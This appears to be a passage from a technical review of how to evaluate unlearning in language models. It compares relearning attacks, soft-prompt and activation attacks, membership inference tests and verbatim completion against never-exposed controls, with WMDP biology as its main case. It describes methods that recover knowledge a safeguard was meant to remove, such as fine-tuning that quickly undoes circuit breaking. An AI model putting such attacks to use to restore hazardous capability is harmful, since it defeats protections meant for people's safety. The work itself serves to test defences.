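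Chen, Xu and colleagues then made the models produce random strings of characters, which no training set could have taught them. One soft token was enough to produce a string of 150 characters, and ten were enough for more than 400. With 94 possible characters, a random string of 150 holds about 980 bits. A soft token for Llama 2 7B consists of 4,096 numbers, or about 65,000 bits at 16 bits each, compared with 15 bits for an ordinary token. A soft prompt therefore has room for the answer, and the attacker can supply it, because the search tunes each prompt on the same answer that then counts as recovered.

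Chen, Xu and colleagues compare the attack to an extreme form of fine-tuning, with one training run per prompt. Their result doesn't rule out every use of soft prompts. If a soft prompt is tuned on some facts and tested on independent ones, it isn't trained on the answers it is supposed to draw out. Testing the same prompt on a never-exposed control could then show how much it raises scores through format and test-taking habits.

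### Relearning next to a control

Dorna and colleagues' relearning test compares an unlearned model with a control after a single pass through the forget set. Other studies follow both kinds of model through longer relearning.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, built a case where the hidden knowledge is certainly there. They trained a language model of 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a control on the English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to match the control's output probabilities on both languages, until the difference was close to zero. They trained a network that started with random weights to imitate the control in the same way, then fine-tuned all three models on Korean for 500 steps.

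The model that had once known Korean relearned it much faster than the control, while the imitator that started from random weights learned it at about the same speed as the control. All three began with nearly the same outputs and were then given the same Korean training, so the difference in speed must come from what was already in the weights. A second experiment gave the same result with addition and subtraction as the retained skills and multiplication and division as the forgotten ones.

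Unlearning methods often aim to match a never-exposed model's outputs, and in this experiment a model matched them almost perfectly while keeping its knowledge. The experiment also shows that the attack can detect hidden knowledge, which a tester needs to establish before treating slow relearning as a sign of removal.

Lee, Foote and colleagues then applied three ordinary unlearning methods, including RMU, and distilled each unlearned model by training a new network to reproduce its outputs. The distilled models relearned much more slowly than the unlearned models, and in some cases their relearning curves came close to that of the model trained on filtered data. RMU did less well in arithmetic. Before distillation, it had left accuracy on multiplication and division at 6.8%, against 1.3% for a method that pushes the model towards uniform guesses, and knowledge that still shows in the outputs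 can pass to the new network.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) gives testers a scale for interpreting relearning attacks. Shilov and colleagues trained 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia and tried to keep them from learning biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. A weak filter removed the biology articles, and a strict filter also removed those on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. Their own method, selective gradient masking, trains on the biology articles but lets them update only a small set of designated weights, which the developer sets to zero at the end of training.

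They fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other articles and counted the steps until its loss on biology (how badly it predicts biology text) fell to that of a model trained on everything.

| Model | Steps to reach the full model's loss | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

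The filtered models supply the baseline that Deeb and Roger found missing from relearning tests. These models had to learn biology from scratch, and they needed more than six times as much text as the 13 million tokens used to retrain the RMU model. Without that comparison, a tester could reasonably think the 13 million tokens, roughly a tenth of the biology the full model saw in training, had taught the RMU model the subject from scratch. The results for the two filters differ by only 25 steps, so the choice of filter hardly affects this conclusion. The experiment measured only how well the models predicted biology articles, because they were too small to get useful scores on tests such as WMDP.

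The model trained with selective gradient masking was trained on the biology articles, so it counts as exposed, yet it needed as many fine-tuning steps as the strictly filtered control. Over the first 150 steps, its biology loss was even higher than the control's. General weakness could be part of the reason, since its loss on other subjects was also slightly higher. Shilov and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their general loss matched the masked model's. In the later steps, the masked model's loss curve joined that of the weakly filtered model.

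*UNO*, the study of image generators, tested relearning with 20 forgotten images and 50 steps. Its score is the rise in the share of generated images classified as the forgotten class, divided by the corresponding rise in the retrained control. Scores ranged from 0 to 0.315 for MNIST models that had unlearned the digit 1, and from 1.329 to 1.529 for CelebA models that had unlearned male faces.

Each score comes from one run and 128 generated images. The published ratios are consistent with the control gaining 111 images of the forgotten class on MNIST and 70 on CelebA, in which case the unlearned CelebA models gained between 93 and 107. Random sampling of images gives the difference between two such counts a standard error of about seven or eight, so sampling alone is unlikely to explain gaps of 23 or more. A single run can't show how much the result would vary with another control or another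 choice of 20 images.

The MNIST model that scored zero had been unlearned by plain gradient ascent, and its pictures had become unrecognisable. It probably failed to relearn the digit because it could hardly generate any digit. Most of the other MNIST models still produced good images, yet recovered only about 26% to 29% as much as the control. Unlearning may have trained them to avoid the digit, so the attack first had to reverse that avoidance, whereas the control had never learned the digit. Recovery was measured only once, after 50 steps, so it is unclear whether those models would soon have caught up.

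### Reading the whole curve

The verdict can depend on when a tester stops an attack. The invented figures below show percentage accuracy on a four-option test as fine-tuning continues.

| Fine-tuning steps | Never-exposed control | Unlearned, knowledge hidden | Unlearned, model damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 28 | 26 |
| 20 | 43 | 56 | 29 |
| 200 | 55 | 63 | 48 |
| 2,000 | 66 | 67 | 65 |

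Before the attack, both unlearned models are below the floor. After 2,000 steps all three models score about the same, because the fine-tuning has taught them the subject. Only the measurements in between reveal the model with hidden knowledge, which is 13 points above the control after 20 steps. Its lead then shrinks as the control learns. Write n for the number of steps. The quantity to follow is

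excess(n) = A(tested, n) − A(control, n)

with both models receiving the same data in the same order. A positive excess that appears early and fades later is the pattern to expect from hidden knowledge.

Comparing total gains would be misleading here. The control gains 26 points and both unlearned models gain 39, so the damaged model would look as if it had retained as much hidden knowledge as the other. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes the same problem in comparing two unlearned models that start from different accuracies. It addresses this by saving each model after every epoch of unlearning, attacking all the saved versions, and comparing pairs that had nearly the same accuracy before the attack. The tester can't lower a never-exposed control's starting accuracy without damaging the control, so the tester should compare its score with the unlearned model's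 at each step.

Some researchers plot relearning as each model's gain over its starting score, so every curve begins at zero. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) does this for Llama 2 models fine-tuned on the forgotten TOFU answers. The paper's method resists relearning better than gradient ascent, NPO and refusal training, but less well than the retrained control. Starting every curve at zero makes the slopes easy to compare but hides whether a model started above or below the floor.

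Slow relearning can understate how much knowledge a model retained, whereas fast relearning can overstate it. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* attacked 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had gone through unlearning on WMDP. RMU regained about 27 points and its variant Adaptive-RMU about 30, while versions whose general behaviour had collapsed regained little. Those versions might still hold the knowledge in weights that no longer work together. Shilov and colleagues' early-stopped controls address this problem well because they allow a comparison at equal general ability.

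Some attack settings can also fail to reveal knowledge that a model has. Lee, Foote and colleagues fine-tuned at several learning rates and plotted the highest score at each step. Taking the maximum raises every curve slightly by chance, so the control needs the same number of attempts. The tester also has to decide how long to fine-tune, and O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models for up to 10,000 steps.

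Some defences aim to slow fine-tuning without necessarily removing knowledge. Deeb and Roger attacked a model protected by one of them, RepNoise, which adds noise to the network's representations of harmful text. After searching more learning rates and training lengths than they had for other methods, they reached about the same accuracy on the held-out questions as when they fine-tuned the original model.

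## Whether membership tests and verbatim completion show that a text was trained on

Fine-tuning and prompting can show that a model knows a subject, but someone who asked a company to delete a private letter wants to know whether that letter still affects the model. Testers can run a membership test, or they can give the model the opening of the letter and check whether it writes the rest word for word. A model that never saw the letter can test positive on either one.

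### Low loss and the need for a reference

The simplest membership test uses only the model's loss on a text, and counts the text as training data if the loss is below some threshold. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces this test to a 2018 paper by Yeom and colleagues. Training lowers a model's loss on the texts it is trained on, but the kind of text usually affects the loss far more. A model trained on thousands of software licences will have a low loss on a licence that wasn't in its training data. Its loss on a diary full of unusual names may stay high even if it was trained on the diary.

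The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) corrects for this by finding out how hard each text is. Hayes and colleagues start with a pool of texts and train 128 reference models, each on a random half of the pool. Any given text is then in the training data of about 64 reference models and missing from that of the other 64. The tester records the text's loss in every model, which gives one distribution of losses with the text and one without it. If ℓ is the tested model's loss on text x, then

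score(x) = p(ℓ | models trained with x) / p(ℓ | models trained without x)

Suppose a diary entry has an average loss of 3.1 in the models that trained on it and 3.3 in those that didn't, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. If the tested model's loss is 3.1 and the losses follow normal distributions, the likelihood ratio is about 7.4, which favours membership. A licence notice whose losses are around 0.4 in both groups has a ratio of 1, which favours neither conclusion. A plain loss test with a threshold of 1 would classify the licence notice as a member and the diary entry as a non-member.

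The 64 models trained without the text are never-exposed controls for it. LiRA therefore includes a separate false-positive floor for each text, but the tester has to train many models.

### What the strongest attacks achieve

Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text. They measured success by AUC over pairs of one member text and one non-member text. Dorna and colleagues used pairs of models, so the two sets of AUC figures are not comparable.

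When each model was trained for a single pass over its data, as is common in large training runs, the membership attack's best AUC was 0.699, on a model with 85 million parameters. The AUC showed no steady trend as model size increased. It was 0.547 at 489 million parameters, 0.654 at 604 million and 0.553 at about 1 billion. Doubling the number of reference models from 128 to 256 improved the attack by only 0.2%, so adding more would not have helped much.

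Repetition made membership easier to detect. For a 44-million-parameter model, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass over the data and 0.744 after two passes over half as much data. For a 140-million-parameter model, it was 0.797 after ten passes. An unlearning benchmark that fine-tunes a model repeatedly on a small set of texts may therefore make membership tests look more sensitive than they would be for a document that appeared once in pretraining.

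Hayes and colleagues also found that 287 of the 1,000 texts LiRA rated most likely to be in the 140-million-parameter model's training data had never been in it. For many other texts, the attack was correct about half the time, and its result could change when only the random seed changed.

Membership is easier to detect in fine-tuned models. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) compares a fine-tuned model with the pretrained model it started from. The attack checks whether probabilities have mostly risen or fallen at the tokens that the fine-tuned model predicts wrongly. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it identified 14.0% of members, against 1.8% for earlier work. The comparison requires no extra training, but the pretrained model is an imperfect control because it has seen neither the text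 being tested nor the rest of the fine-tuning set. Fine-tuning on news stories could therefore also raise the probabilities of news stories that were not in the set. The tester needs unused stories from the same source to find out how often that happens.

When few of the tested texts are members, many of the texts an attack flags can be non-members, even if its false-alarm rate is low. If half of the tested texts are members, an attack that catches 14% of them with 0.1% false alarms is right about 99% of the time when it flags a text. If only one text in a hundred is a member, it is right about 59% of the time. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports a similar drop in precision for LiRA on models that generalise well, and recommends using LiRA's scores to rank texts instead of labelling a few as certain members.

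### Classifiers that never query the model

Testers often check a membership attack on texts they believe a model trained on and texts it can't have seen. If the two sets differ in some other way, the attack can succeed without detecting any trace of training. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tried to separate members from non-members in eight published datasets of this kind, using only the texts. Their "blind" classifiers beat the best published result on all eight. The table gives four of the datasets.

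| Dataset | Measure | Best published attack | Blind classifier | Clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members caught at 5% false alarms | 43.2% | 94.7% | Words and dates in Wikipedia pages from before 2017 and after 2022 |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 | Words in older books and in books first published in or after 2023 |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against March 2023 | Members caught at 1% false alarms | 5.9% | 10.6% | Years in the citations |
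| arXiv, February against March 2023 | Members caught at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 2.7% | Terms that were more common in February |

For WikiMIA, checking only that a page contained no date later than 2022 caught 52.3% of members at a 5% false-alarm rate, which beat the best attack. Under the citation rule, Das and colleagues classified a paper as a member if it cited nothing from 2022 or later, and this produced no false alarms. In the last dataset the gap was only a month, but articles from March were still about 25 times as likely to mention GPT-4, which OpenAI released that month.

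The 0.2-point lead in the last row means little, because Das and colleagues had to rebuild the two arXiv datasets, which weren't public. On BookMIA, the classifier could learn the names of characters and authors that appeared in both its training and its test snippets. When Das and colleagues put all of each author's snippets in either the training set or the test set, the classifier's AUC fell to 0.803, below the published attack's 0.880. The floor is still about 0.80, rather than the 0.50 a reader would assume.

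Tests of unlearning can have the same fault. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, the two groups of question-answer pairs differ in topic, so a blind classifier could probably separate them by vocabulary alone.

### How later evaluations responded

Das and colleagues recommended evaluating membership tests on models whose developers randomly split texts into training and held-out sets, such as those trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text. But removing duplicates can make the two sets differ, as *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains. For some of the open Pythia models, the developers removed duplicates from the training set but not from the held-out texts. The MIMIR evaluation therefore removed any held-out text that overlapped with the training set, which created a new difference. If a rare document occurs twice, one copy survives when both fall in the training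 set, but both survive when they fall in the held-out set. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which a simple word-count classifier reached an AUC of 0.86 on some of the resulting splits.

Their own solution uses the order of training. Developers shuffle the data before training, so the texts used before a given step have the same distribution as those used after it. Wang and colleagues took Pythia models saved at step 97,000, before the end of the first pass through the data, and used earlier texts as members and later ones as non-members. Blind classifiers trained on 4,000 texts of each kind scored between 0.490 and 0.505, no better than guessing.

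Six published attacks on five sizes of Pythia, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, also performed at about chance. Their 30 AUCs were between 0.487 and 0.513, with standard errors of about 0.013, and none was significantly above 0.5. Wang and colleagues note that attacks may still work on some kinds of text, such as code from GitHub. Because of the cost, they didn't test attacks that use reference models. Hayes and colleagues' results suggest that such attacks would beat chance, since LiRA, which uses reference models, did so on models that were also trained on each text once. The failure of the six attacks is therefore weak evidence that the Pythia models keep no trace of their training texts.

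*Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) responds with a method that takes less work, listing a word-count classifier alongside the attacks it compares.

### An attacker without the model and a model without the data

A blind classifier and a never-exposed control both give a floor for a membership test. The blind classifier shows how well someone could guess from the texts alone which ones were trained on. Running the test on the control shows how much differences between the texts affect that particular test.

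WikiMIA's non-member pages are about events of 2023, while its member pages are about earlier events. A model trained in 2022 will tend to have higher loss on the non-member pages because it hasn't read about those events. The same would be true of a control model trained on the same data without the member pages, because it would still have read about the earlier events elsewhere. A loss test would therefore give the control an AUC above 0.5, even though it never trained on any of the pages. Das and colleagues cite an experiment by Duan and colleagues in which attacks on Pythia models improved as the gap in dates between members and non-members grew, as one would expect if the attacks were partly measuring the date.

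Three invented cases, with AUCs for the same loss test, show why the floors can disagree.

| How forget-set texts differ from comparison texts | Blind classifier | Attack on control | Attack on tested model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only by random assignment | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Their subject is easier to predict | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Their page headers look different, which barely changes the loss | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

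In the second case the attack has detected no exposure, because it does equally well on a model that never saw the forget set. In the third, the control shows that the headers didn't help the attack, and the remaining 0.15 is evidence of exposure, even though the blind classifier does far better than the attack and Das and colleagues' standard would make the evaluation worthless. They say that one can't rule out that an attack works from features of the data, which is right for the foundation models they studied, because those had no control. A high blind score is a good reason to find better comparison texts or train a control, but the tester shouldn't subtract it from the attack's score.

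Random assignment removes both problems, but it is rarely possible for unlearning. A forget set is usually about one person or subject, and no comparison set will match it exactly.

### PrivLeak

The measure PrivLeak puts the control into the score. The tester runs a membership test on the forget set and on comparison texts that neither model has seen, calculates the AUC for the unlearned model and for the control, and then computes

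PrivLeak = (AUC(unlearned) − AUC(control)) / AUC(control)

Suppose the forget-set texts are slightly easier to predict than the comparison texts, so the control's AUC is 0.60. An unlearned model with an AUC of 0.66 has a PrivLeak of 0.10. Its AUC is 0.16 above chance, but the control's is already 0.10 above chance without any exposure to the texts. If the full model's AUC is 0.90, its PrivLeak is 0.50, which shows that the test can detect exposure. The tester needs the full model's score because, for a text that appeared only once in the pretraining data, the full model's AUC may be hardly higher than the control's. An unlearned model would then get a good score whether or not unlearning had worked.

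Suppose another method leaves the AUC at 0.30, for a PrivLeak of −0.50. The forget-set texts then look less familiar to the model than texts it never saw. The method may have pushed their probabilities too far down, as GradDiff did in Dorna and colleagues' comparison, or it may have damaged the model so that it writes nonsense whenever the subject comes up. In both cases, an attacker who treats unusually high loss as the sign of deleted text gets an AUC of 0.70, higher than the 0.60 the attacker would get from a model that had never trained on the texts.

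The sign has this meaning only if a higher test score means "more likely a member". If the scores are ordered the other way, a negative PrivLeak means leftover traces, so a report of PrivLeak should include the full model's value to show which sign indicates them. Small negative values may be noise. With 100 texts on each side, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is about 0.04, so a PrivLeak of −0.05 is very weak evidence.

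Dividing by the control's AUC also caps PrivLeak at 1/AUC(control) − 1. The cap is 1.00 when the control's AUC is 0.50 but only 0.11 when it is 0.90, even for a model that retained everything. If the comparison texts are a poor match for the forget set, a low PrivLeak is almost guaranteed.

### Texts that a model completes without having seen them

Completing a long passage word for word seems to be much better evidence of training than a difference in loss, but less so when the text is predictable. If a model that never read a passage ranks the correct next token first half the time, its chance of getting 25 in a row is about 1 in 34 million, treating the tokens as independent. If it does so 90% of the time, the chance is 7%, and at 99% it is 78%.

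Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, used controls to measure how often models do this. They trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text, prompted it with the first 25 tokens of every training document, and kept the 151,598 cases in which its top predictions matched the next 25 tokens exactly. Then they deleted these 50-token sequences from the data, trained a new model from scratch and gave it the same prompts.

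The definition of deleting a sequence mattered a great deal. The weakest filter removed only exact copies. Stronger filters removed any 50-token window that shared 20, 10 or 5 consecutive tokens with one of the sequences.

| Filter removes windows that match on | Training tokens removed | Sequences the new model still completed | Kinds of text that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 tokens | 0.05% | 40.1% | Web templates, study-guide citations, widely quoted passages |
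| 20 in a row | 0.6% | 8.0% | Slide transcripts that repeat their title, tables of place data, the US Constitution |
| 10 in a row | 1.6% | 2.6% | Repeated headings, days of the week, the alphabet |
| 5 in a row | 31% | 1.1% | Times tables, numbered lists, lists of states, repeated phrases |

Models of 304 million to 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results, from 40% to 48% with the weakest filter and from 1.0% to 1.8% with the strongest.

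Liu and colleagues searched the training data for near-duplicates of six of the sequences that the new models still completed, and found some for all six. One sequence was the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, which other pages quote with an ellipsis or slightly different punctuation. Another was a contents list of the form "1 Problem 1, 2 Problem 2", and one of its near-duplicates was a list with "Article" in place of "Problem". Six is a small sample, but the random examples they print for every filter look much the same. They found no case where a model produced, by chance, a distinctive passage it had never been trained on.

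These percentages can be used to estimate roughly how strongly a completion suggests that a model trained on the text. The first model completed all 151,598 sequences because Liu and colleagues chose them that way, and a model trained without the exact copies completed 40%. For text like this, a completion is therefore at most 2.5 times as likely from a model that trained on the exact sequence as from one that didn't. If the comparison is with the model trained on the most strongly filtered data, it is at most 92 times as likely. Both figures are upper limits because a second model trained on the full data wouldn't complete every sequence that the first one did. The strongest filter also deleted nearly a third of the data, so the completion rate may have dropped partly because the model had less to learn from.

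The model that scored 40% is a poor never-exposed control because it was trained on near-copies of many of the sequences. Its score can serve as the floor for testing whether a model has lost one exact wording, but using it to test for the loss of a text's content would hide knowledge that the model kept after unlearning.

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues took passages of about 250 tokens that were too recent for the models to have read, including part of a *New York Times* article. They made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each, for example by replacing tokens at random positions or switching letters between upper and lower case, and kept the undamaged stretches too short for an overlap filter to catch. After a little fine-tuning on these copies, Gemma and Qwen models completed the original passages almost or exactly word for word. Even the smallest model, with half a billion parameters,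 did so when half of the tokens in each copy were random. A developer who checked the data for overlap would have certified these models as never exposed to the passages, although the models had learned them from that data.

### The replication on OLMo-2-1B

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the test with the weakest filter on OLMo-2-1B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters. They found passages that a partly trained version of the model completed word for word, picked 1,000 of them, and replaced every training sequence that contained one. They then retrained the model on 210 billion tokens. The same run included nine other experiments, so they checked that the data for those experiments did not reintroduce the passages.

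The new model completed 74.4% of the missing passages according to the main text, or above 60% according to the appendix, compared with 40% for Liu and colleagues' model. On either figure, it could still complete most of the passages after exact copies were removed. The difference may come from the kind of text, since many of the memorised passages were software licences or other boilerplate, such as invitations to search for relatives on a genealogy website. Six times as much training data also leaves more room for near-copies. Bordt and Pawelczyk didn't try the stronger filters, so their result supports the high rate after exact deletion but provides no evidence about the 1% that remained after the strictest filter.

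Their curve for the original OLMo-2-1B also shows the effect of selection. The model completed more of the 1,000 passages at the checkpoint they had used to find them than at any other, although every checkpoint came from a training run that included the passages.

### When a completion is evidence of exposure

Verbatim completion is good evidence that a model was trained on a passage when the passage is long, unpredictable and has no near-copies in the retain set. If an unlearned model completes a private letter word for word, general knowledge of how letters are written can't reasonably explain it. Completing the Apache licence, however, doesn't show whether a particular file containing that licence was in the training data. A never-exposed control lets a tester distinguish these cases without judging how predictable each passage is. The tester gives both models the same openings and sets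 aside any passage the control also completes. The filter that produced the control has to remove near-copies too, or the tester will set aside passages that the unlearned model did retain.

If someone asks a developer to delete a letter, it may not matter whether the model learned it from the exact file or from a quotation on another page. The quotation also contains the person's information, so the developer should probably have included it in the forget set. If someone only wants the model to stop producing a passage, the developer would need to block the output as well as unlearn the text. Liu and colleagues point out that retraining a model without a text doesn't guarantee that it won't produce that text, so unlearning that perfectly matched retraining wouldn't either.

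A failed completion test is much weaker evidence that a text was absent. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be members in Hayes and colleagues' study, 713 were members, but the model was very unlikely to reproduce any of them. Even for the text that was easiest to extract, an attacker who prompted the model with the first 50 tokens would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of getting it to produce the next 50.

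## How much a model can score on a subject kept out of its training

A retrained model can complete a deleted passage when near-copies remain in its data, and knowledge of a subject is harder to trace than a passage. When a model answers a biology question correctly without training on the relevant papers, the fact may have appeared in a document that the filter missed, or the model may have inferred the answer from textbook biology or from clues in the wording of the options. To separate these sources, researchers need models that differ only in whether they trained on the subject.

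### An unfiltered model and its filtered twins

O'Brien and colleagues trained such models for biology, each on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were English web text. The last 50 billion, used in a stage called annealing, were half web text and half scientific papers, Wikipedia articles and instruction-following examples. The researchers put a lot of science into this stage so that the unfiltered model would learn enough biology for the effect of a filter to be visible. The filtered models trained on a little of their remaining data more than once to reach the same number of tokens.

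The strong filter removes any document that contains two or more terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms, which Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, extracted from papers in WMDP's forget set. It removed 8.42% of the web documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The weak filter treats the web text the same way, but in the annealing stage a trained classifier reviews the flagged documents and keeps the ones it rates as harmless. It removed 4.96% of the annealing documents. Both filters remove a lot of harmless text. Even the weak one removed a Wikipedia page about a basketball tournament cancelled because of Covid-19.

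The models remain closely matched in other respects. On MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, the unfiltered model scored 44.9%, the weakly filtered one 44.8% and the strongly filtered one 43.2%. The pretraining runs together used a computing contract worth $476,000, which gives an idea of the cost of never-exposed controls even for models this small.

### Taking the clues out of the test

Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP, so O'Brien and colleagues made two corrected versions of the test.

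For one version of the test, O'Brien and colleagues gave three larger models only the four answer options for each question, without the question. Llama 3.3 70B picked the correct option 54.7% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. They then dropped the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly, which left 868.

In the other version, the prompt contains the question but not the four options. The tester calculates the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation, corrects for length, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. This doesn't work for 197 of the questions, such as those with an option like "Both A and C", so 1,076 remain. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Guessing would score 25% in every column.

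| Model | All 1,273 questions | 405 guessable questions | 868 other questions | 1,076 questions without options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 | 36.3 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 | 24.4 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 | 26.8 |

Without options, both filtered models are at chance, because the standard error on 1,076 questions is about 1.3 points. On the 868 questions they score nine or ten points above chance, which is more than five standard errors. O'Brien and colleagues also trained two models with other combinations of the filters. These followed the same pattern, with 35.3% and 36.8% on the 868 questions and 25.7% and 25.2% without options. (Elsewhere in the paper the strongly filtered model scores 35.4% on the 868 questions, so differences of less than a point mean nothing.)

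The floor therefore depends heavily on the form of the test. For these models, it is about 15 points above guessing on the full benchmark, about 10 points above guessing on the 868 questions, and zero when no answer options are given.

### Clues that remain in the corrected test

The answer options in the 868 remaining questions still contain clues. Llama 3.3 70B answered 696 of the original 1,273 questions correctly from the options alone. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 405 of those, which leaves 291 correct answers among the 868, or 33.5%. The same subtraction gives 28.7% for Llama 4 Scout and 26.8% for OLMo 2 32B. These figures probably understate the remaining clues, because the selection removed questions that the three models had answered correctly. The filtered models, which did see the questions, scored about 34% or 35%, so most of their margin over guessing could come from clues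 in the options.

Some of the guessable questions also test knowledge, however. On these 405 questions, the strong filter lowered accuracy by 24 points and the weak filter by 17, more than on any other part of the test. If style alone were enough to answer them, a model without the biology should have done nearly as well as one with it. Sometimes only one of the four options is a true statement about the virus, and a model that knows the virus can recognise it without reading the question. Dropping all the guessable questions therefore removes some good evidence of exposure. The unfiltered model leads the strongly filtered one by 12.9 points on the full test but by only 8.5 on the remaining 868 questions.

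Larger models can use such clues better, so the floor is likely to rise with ability. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.7% on the full benchmark from the options alone, 15 points more than the strongly filtered model scored when given the questions too. Llama 3.3 probably knows a good deal of biology, so its score is not a floor. But the floor for a much more capable model is probably above 40%.

### What raises a filtered model's score

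A filter that removed many multiple-choice exercises could lower a model's score by reducing its practice with the format rather than its knowledge of the subject. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on 98,764 multiple-choice documents from MMLU's training material, screened with the list of blocked terms. On the 868 questions, the unfiltered model gained 2.1 points and the filtered one 2.0. The gap stayed at just under 10 points, so lack of practice doesn't explain the filtered model's lower score.

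An attack on the activations had a larger effect. O'Brien and colleagues searched for changes to the activations at five layers that would make a model answer 32 held-out questions correctly, then applied the same changes on the rest of the test. They found the attack "surprisingly effective" against the filtered models on multiple choice, but it failed when the models couldn't see the options. They suspect that it gave the models general habits for answering multiple-choice questions, which is the most likely explanation because 32 questions can't contain the answers to hundreds of others. Someone who ran the same attack on an unlearned model, using only multiple choice, could see a similar rise in score and mistake it for recovered knowledge.

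Training filtered models on false biology often raised their test scores, although O'Brien and colleagues expected it to lower them further. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the papers in WMDP's forget set to contain wrong information, then mixed the results into the annealing stage. One version replaced advanced terms, names and numbers with plausible but incorrect ones. The other kept each paragraph's subject but filled it with garbled school-level facts about cells. In later fine-tuning attacks, the models trained on these texts did learn slightly more slowly when tested by multiple choice.

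False statements shouldn't teach true answers, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest that text that sounds like biology made the models better at exploiting patterns in the test. The texts may also have taught some correct biology. For the subtler version, Claude was told to leave common-knowledge biology unchanged, and a model may have learned background from it that helps rule out wrong options. In either case, a higher score after training on related text doesn't show that the text contained the answers.

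### Fine-tuning curves and open-book questions

O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned their filtered models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles not selected for biology, and the models' scores did not change. They did the same to models that had trained on unfiltered data and then gone through circuit breaking, a post-training method that pushes the activations for hazardous text away from their original direction. In those models, the safeguard quickly stopped working. If WikiText had taught the subject, the filtered models would have improved too, so the circuit-broken models must already have had the knowledge in their weights.

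The other text was WMDP's forget set, which includes papers used to write the benchmark's questions, so this attack can teach the answers directly. O'Brien and colleagues ran it four times, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, or two passes through the papers. Two runs updated all the weights, and two updated only small added matrices. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the models with post-training safeguards.

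These curves give testers a floor for relearning by showing how fast a model of this size learns the subject from the source papers. Łucki and colleagues restored almost all of an RMU model's score with only five abstracts, far faster than any of the filtered models learned. The longest attack in the ten earlier studies that O'Brien and colleagues list for comparison ran for 3,000 steps.

A model can also score low because it can't handle the subject, even when given the facts. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from 1,000 abstracts, and gave each question to the models with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they could read the abstract, which shows that they understood the questions and could use the information. Their poor scores without it therefore reflect missing facts.

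Models with circuit breaking did badly on the open-book questions, even though the answer was in the prompt, because their processing of the subject had broken down. An open-book test is therefore an easy check to add to any claim of absent knowledge. If a model fails with the answer in view, its failure without the answer is no evidence of ignorance. The distinction between ignorance and broken processing disappeared under the heaviest attack in the study, which combined fine-tuning with an abstract in the prompt and which no model resisted, whatever safeguard it had.

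### Missed documents or generic inference

The filtered models' margin on the 868 questions could come from documents that the filter missed, or from generic inference based on textbook biology or clues in the answer options.

O'Brien and colleagues can't rule out that their list of terms missed relevant documents. On a labelled test set, the list caught 98% of the documents related to WMDP's subjects. But most of those documents were scientific papers, or rewritten versions of them, from the same collection that supplied the terms. The related web pages in the set all came from text that the list had already flagged, so it couldn't miss them. Adding these 1,027 pages raised the share caught from 98.0% to 98.2%, the increase expected if every page was caught. Nobody knows how much relevant text got through in news articles, forum posts or lecture notes, which O'Brien and colleagues did not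 measure because labelling enough of the real training data would have taken too much work.

Even so, missed documents probably explain little of the margin. On the 868 questions, the unfiltered model scored 8.5 points higher than the strongly filtered model, which still scored 9.7 points above chance. To explain all of that margin, the documents the filter missed would have had to raise the score more than the ones it removed. That is possible if a model learns most of a fact from its first few mentions, or if the filter missed far more than 2%.

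But facts learned from documents the filter missed should also help when the options are hidden. The unfiltered model scores 18 points above chance on the 868 questions and 11 points above chance without options, so each point above chance on the 868 questions corresponds to roughly 0.6 points without options. If the filtered models' margin above chance on the 868 questions came from the same kind of knowledge, they would have scored about 31% without options. The highest of their four scores was 26.8%, about three standard errors lower. The 31% estimate is rough because the two sets contain different questions.

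Changing the filter also made little difference. Looser settings let more documents through, so if missed documents raised scores much, the models trained with looser settings should have scored higher. The four filtered models show no such trend. This evidence is weaker because all four filters start from the same list of terms, and a document with fewer than two of those terms passed all four filters.

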